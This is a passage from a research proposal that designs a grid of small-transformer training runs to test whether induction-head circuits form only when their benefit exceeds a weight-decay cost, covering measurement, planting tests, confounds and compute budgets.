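- Size: 1, 4, 16 or 64 million parameters, which roughly means doubling the width of a four-layer transformer at each step.
- Price: a weight penalty λ of 0, 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003 or 0.001.
- Data frequency: the circuit helps on 0%, 1% or 4% of all predictions. At 0%, the data still contain random passages, but none of them repeats.
- Seed: ten for each combination.

This makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 10 = 600 runs, each on a billion tokens. The penalty belongs inside the loss, as in the objective J = L + λ‖θ‖², so that a price in units of loss can be calculated. (AdamW, the usual optimiser for transformers, shrinks the weights in a separate step, which gives only an approximate price.)

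The experiment uses five cost levels because two can mislead, as a weight-decay sweep in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) shows. With ten seeds per value, no network grokked at a weight decay of 0.001 or 0.01, all of them did from 0.1 to 1.0, three did at 2.0, and none did at 5.0. A researcher who tested only two values could have concluded that weight decay helps, hurts or makes no difference, depending on the pair. The failures at the two ends may also have different causes. At 0.1, the networks grokked after about 12,700 steps, and the paper's theory predicts that the delay grows roughly in inverse proportion to weight decay. At 0.01, grokking could therefore take on the order of 100,000 steps, so those runs may have been too short.

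Crossed grids of this kind are feasible. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) trained models of 25 million to 1 billion parameters at three strengths of weight decay, with the same 53 combinations of model size and data for single-pass training at each strength. The goal was to fit loss curves, but anyone with checkpoints from such a grid could also look for circuits in them.

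### Measuring the circuit

The measurement has to detect partial growth, or a gradual onset will look like a jump. Musat and colleagues reduced the induction head in a class of simplified two-layer transformers to three numbers, which give the strength of previous-token attention, matching and copying.

In an ordinary transformer, similar quantities can come from attention patterns and outputs on repeated random tokens. Call them a, m and c, and scale each so that 0 is the average for untrained networks and 1 is a fully working part. The score is then

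s = (a · m · c)^(1/3).

If a is 0.9, m is 0.2 and c is 0.5, s is about 0.45. The experiment should also record the three parts separately, because s is zero whenever one of them is missing, even if the other two are complete. The behavioural measure is the loss on the second copy of each passage.

A score taken from the single best head would understate structure in large networks, which may spread a job over many heads. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any one of 288 heads changed the model's preference for the right label by at most 0.12 nats. Removing 24 of them together raised it by 1.90 nats, because these heads had been suppressing the most recent label. In a 3.4-million-parameter transformer that they trained from scratch, one or two heads did all the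 label lookup. The score should therefore add up contributions over all heads in a layer.

Even then, the probe could miss an early form of the circuit that works differently from the finished one. Saving about 40 checkpoints per run, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, would let researchers re-examine training with a better probe later. They should also test each network on sequences where the expected circuit and any shortcut give different answers, which is how Dong discovered that some networks were subtracting sums.

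### What each account predicts

For each size and data frequency, the boundary is the price at which the average score falls below one half.

| Change | Cost account | By-product account | Search account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher price | Circuit disappears once price exceeds benefit | No effect | Onset may shift, but the circuit still forms eventually |
| Repeats help on 4% of predictions, not 1% | Boundary moves to a higher price at every size | No effect | Earlier onset |
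| No repeats | No circuit at any size | Circuit above a critical size | No circuit |
| Four times as many training steps | Boundary stays where it is | No effect | Small networks catch up with large ones |
| Different seed | Little effect away from the boundary | Little effect | Onset times scatter widely |
| Circuit built in at the start | Decays where price exceeds benefit | Outcome depends on size alone | Persists, even where fresh networks fail to form it |

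In the by-product column, scale means parameter count. If scale also includes training steps, both the by-product and search accounts predict that longer training would help. The runs without repeats would then distinguish the two accounts, since only the by-product account predicts a circuit there. Like the random-label controls for silent neurons, these runs remove what the structure could be useful for.

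Gao and Gao ran a small version of this comparison. Pretrained models contain what they call a gate, a signal that some label has already appeared twice, which makes the model more likely to look labels up. When they trained small transformers on data where looking up a label always gave the right answer, none of six runs formed a gate. They then changed the data so that labels that never repeated didn't help predict the answer. Four of five runs learned this version, and all four formed a gate. The architecture was the same, so size can't explain the difference. However, five runs are too few to say much about the role of chance.

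The data-frequency row doesn't separate the cost account from the search account by itself, because rarer data also slow the search. In Musat and colleagues' model, a network first memorises common pairs of tokens, and the induction head then gets a learning signal only from cases that the memorised pairs don't predict. If 5% of tokens are too rare to memorise and 5% of the others have an unusual successor, the signal shrinks to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about a tenth of its original strength. The circuit could then be absent at the end of a run either because its benefit is below the cost threshold or because it is growing at a tenth of the speed. Longer training distinguishes these two explanations.

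Another way to change the speed is to repeat the relevant pair more often within one sequence. Musat and colleagues proved that, in long contexts, the circuit's learning signal grows in proportion to the number of repeats. The benefit of a finished circuit hardly changes, because it needs only one earlier occurrence. The circuit can work with slightly smaller weights, though, because with four occurrences sharing the attention, the match score can be lower by ln 4, or about 1.4, for the same total attention.

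### One cell of the grid

Suppose repeats help on 1% of predictions in the 4-million-parameter network with λ = 0.0003. Guessing among 64 tokens gives a loss of ln 64, or 4.16 nats. If a working circuit reduces this to 0.16, it lowers the loss by 4 nats on 1% of predictions, so its average benefit is 0.04 nats per prediction.

Researchers have to estimate the circuit's weight penalty in separate pilot runs, because otherwise the cost account could fit any outcome. They could train networks of each size on repeated passages alone and find the smallest sum of squared weights with which the circuit still works. If that sum is 200, the penalty in this cell is 0.0003 × 200 = 0.06, which is more than the benefit, so the cost account predicts that the circuit will be absent. At λ = 0.0001 the penalty is 0.02, below the benefit, so the circuit should form. When repeats help on 4% of predictions,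 the benefit is 0.16, and the circuit should form at λ = 0.0003 too, but not at 0.001, where the penalty is 0.20.

Size can still matter under the cost account. If the pilot runs show that the 16-million-parameter network needs only 100 units of squared weight, its weight penalty at λ = 0.0003 is 0.03, and the circuit should form there with repeats at 1%. A shift with size that the pilot runs and the value of the lost capacity don't predict would contradict the account. Capacity is harder to measure than squared weight. One way is to hold a working circuit fixed, train the rest of the network around it, and see how much worse the network becomes at predicting the background text.

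Under the by-product account, the weight penalty does not affect whether the circuit forms. If the critical size lies between 4 and 16 million parameters, the circuit should be absent from this cell and present in the corresponding cell for the larger network, whether or not the data contains repeats.

Suppose two of the ten seeds form the circuit. If waiting times are memoryless, so that each stretch of training has the same chance of success, the chance of failing four stretches in a row is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. Training four times as long should then give about six successes in total. The cost account predicts no further successes, and the two that occurred would also need explaining, perhaps by an overestimate of the cost. Slow search doesn't have to be memoryless, though. If progress is steady but hidden, as Barak and colleagues found, all ten seeds might fail at the usual training length and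 succeed soon afterwards.

Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. If that chance is 10%, all ten runs will fail 35% of the time. Runs that end without the circuit should be included, with their waits recorded as longer than the run. When Dong left such runs out, the median wait was 15–19% too short.

A small network that lacks a circuit may only be slow to form it. On a task that needed two parts, Dong found that reducing the width from 256 to 96 and then to 64 raised the median time to form the circuit from 300 steps to 900 and then to 2,000. Someone who stopped training at 500 steps would have concluded that only the widest network could typically form it. Dong attributes the delay to competition for capacity, so this result doesn't show that search is the only difference between the sizes.

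### The planting test

Researchers pair each of the 600 runs with a second run that starts with a working induction circuit. They can set the circuit's weights by hand or copy them from a trained network. They hold the circuit fixed for a short time while the rest of the network adjusts to it, then release it and track the score. A circuit whose cost exceeds its benefit should decay, as it did in the networks that went back to memorising. If the circuit persists in cells where fresh networks never form it, training probably failed to find it in those networks.

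*Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2024) is a good precedent for this. It studies Mamba, an architecture that compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. Mamba models had been poor at copying long strings, and the size of the state, though a natural explanation, was evidently not the cause. Trockman and colleagues changed only the starting weights, so that some layers began by behaving roughly like attention. A four-layer Mamba then learned within a few hundred steps to copy strings twice as long as those in training with reasonable accuracy, whereas earlier work had reported tens of thousands of steps.

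When nobody knows how to build a structure by hand, a weaker version of the experiment is to start from a network trained on an easier task. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), this shortened the plateau, apparently because the network already had usable representations of its input tokens.

The most serious objection is that a planted circuit can survive even when the objective would be lower without it. In *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks first trained under a weaker penalty kept an accurate solution at penalties where networks trained from scratch failed to find it. Random noise can eventually dislodge a network from such a state, but Ladewig and colleagues expect this to be rare. The three-weight chain has the same problem between γ = 0.397, above which the connection no longer lowers the objective,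 and γ = 0.472, where the connection collapses. At γ = 0.45, a planted connection survives with an objective of 0.546, although an empty network would have 0.500.

One remedy is to compare the full objective J of the planted network with that of its fresh twin. If the planted network has the lower J, the fresh network's search missed a better solution. If it has the higher J, the planted circuit persists only because training is stuck at a worse solution. This test works only if both networks have trained long enough to settle, and it should average J over seeds because the differences may be small.

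The opposite error is also possible, because a worthwhile circuit may disappear for technical reasons. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) planted attention patterns for four Boolean tasks and measured how far they had moved after 90 epochs, using KL divergence, which is zero for identical patterns. Patterns stored in a special mask ended at 0.011 to 0.208, while patterns built into the ordinary query and key weights ended at 2.24 to 2.87. The mask was also trainable, so how long a planted pattern lasts depends partly on which parameters hold it. The planted circuit should therefore use the same weights as a circuit that forms naturally. A useful control is to plant an equally large but useless circuit, such as heads that always attend seven tokens back, and measure how fast it decays.

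Planting only one or two of the three parts, as in Dong's missing-parts grid, would also show which part is hard to find.

### Weight decay changes more than the price

Networks usually rescale their activations between layers. If a layer's output goes straight into such a rescaling, halving all of the layer's weights leaves the result unchanged, but each training step then changes the weights' direction more. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) describes this through an effective learning rate, often of the form η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the size of the weights. Halving the weights quadruples this rate. If a circuit appears earlier under strong weight decay, the cause may therefore be faster learning.

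One control is to adjust the learning rate so that runs with different penalties have the same effective learning rate throughout training. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) did this with a 124-million-parameter Llama model, and the loss curves with and without weight decay nearly coincided. If the boundary in the proposed grid also disappeared under this control, it would no longer be evidence for a cost threshold.

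Researchers disagree about how much weight size itself matters for grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the effective learning rate and not to weight size alone. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, under strong weight decay, networks grokked at almost the same weight size (48.9, 48.7 and 49.1) across a tenfold range of learning rates, though the time they took varied sevenfold. The learning rate could mainly determine how soon a network reaches a threshold weight size. But that threshold rose from 49 to 63 when weight decay was a tenth as strong, so it isn't a fixed property of the task.

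If a network can rescale its layers so that a circuit's weights shrink without weakening the circuit, a penalty on those weights barely discourages the circuit from forming. The proposed networks should therefore not allow such rescaling. It would also help to test a second kind of constraint, such as a penalty on each connection or a set of extra skills that compete for the same heads. An effect of the learning rate is unlikely to move the boundary by the predicted amount under both the weight penalty and the second constraint.

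Each run must also last long enough for the penalty to take effect. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, AdamW removes a fraction ηλ of each weight per step, so the effect of weight decay builds up over about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 10,000 steps when η is 0.001 and λ is 0.1. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) compared training with and without weight decay for only 2,000 steps, less than this timescale for the wider networks, and found that the loss differed by at most 0.4%. Weight decay is especially likely to act too slowly in wide networks because engineers often give them a lower learning rate. In one comparison, *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) lowered the learning rate sixteenfold for the wider network, which would make weight decay act sixteen times more slowly if λ stayed the same. A run in the grid should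 count only after the total size of its weights has levelled off.

*Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) notes that the learning rate, the optimiser and the starting weights can also shift the observed boundary. The exact threshold at which the circuit disappears is therefore weaker evidence than the direction and rough size of its shift when the benefit changes.

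### Comparing sizes fairly

After a billion tokens, the 64-million-parameter network has used 64 times as much compute as the smallest one and probably has a lower loss. Matching on compute would mean training the smallest network on 64 billion tokens, and it might then form the circuit only because it trained for longer. Matching on overall loss could pair a small network that has the circuit with a larger one that lacks it but predicts background text better, because the circuit itself lowers the loss. Matching only on background-text loss would be safer.

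Researchers also haven't settled whether equal loss means equal ability. Du and colleagues' results suggest that it does, but *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that larger models did better on downstream tasks at the same loss. It also reports that scores kept improving after the loss had stopped falling. With enough checkpoints, researchers can compare the same runs at equal tokens, compute and background loss, and a real effect of size should appear in all three comparisons.

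Pooling results across model sizes would be a mistake. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits across five models and found Simpson's paradox, a pooled trend that disappears or reverses within the groups, in 47 of 80 pairs of structural and functional measures. The paper concluded that five models were too few to separate the effect of size from other things that changed with it. Four sizes have the same problem, so the main comparisons should be between prices and frequencies within each size.

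Even a clean result might not carry over to large models. Encouragingly, Gao and Gao found the same kinds of parts, including the gate, in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models were better at following examples whose labels contradicted the meaning of the words, but this was because existing parts changed in strength, not because a new part formed. However, they studied only one narrow behaviour in fully trained models from one family. A structure such as the J-space might not exist in a 64-million-parameter network, in which case a grid of small networks could not show whether it forms at a cost threshold.

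### What larger versions would cost

Training takes roughly C = 6ND operations, as Zhao and Ren note, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 600 small runs need about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. If one GPU performs 10¹⁴ useful operations per second on networks this small, the runs take about 210 hours. The planted twins double that, and extending every original run to four times its length adds 640 hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the programme costs around $3,200.

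The estimates for larger models assume 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and GPUs that perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Sizes in the grid | GPU-hours for 600 runs | Cost of 600 runs | With twins and longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million to 1 billion (70, 160 and 410 million, 1 billion) | 15,000 | $45,000 | $225,000 |
| 1 to 8 billion (1, 2, 4 and 8 billion) | 1.1 million | $3.2 million | $16 million |

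Because the number of training tokens grows with the number of parameters, a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute to train. In the bottom row, the 8-billion-parameter runs account for three quarters of the compute.

Researchers wouldn't need to run the full grid at that size. They could use the smaller networks to predict the boundary for the 8-billion-parameter model, publish the prediction, and then train models only at settings on either side of it. Two prices, two data frequencies and three seeds would take 12 runs and cost about $190,000. Three seeds are too few to measure the spread in onset times, but they could show whether the boundary is roughly where predicted.
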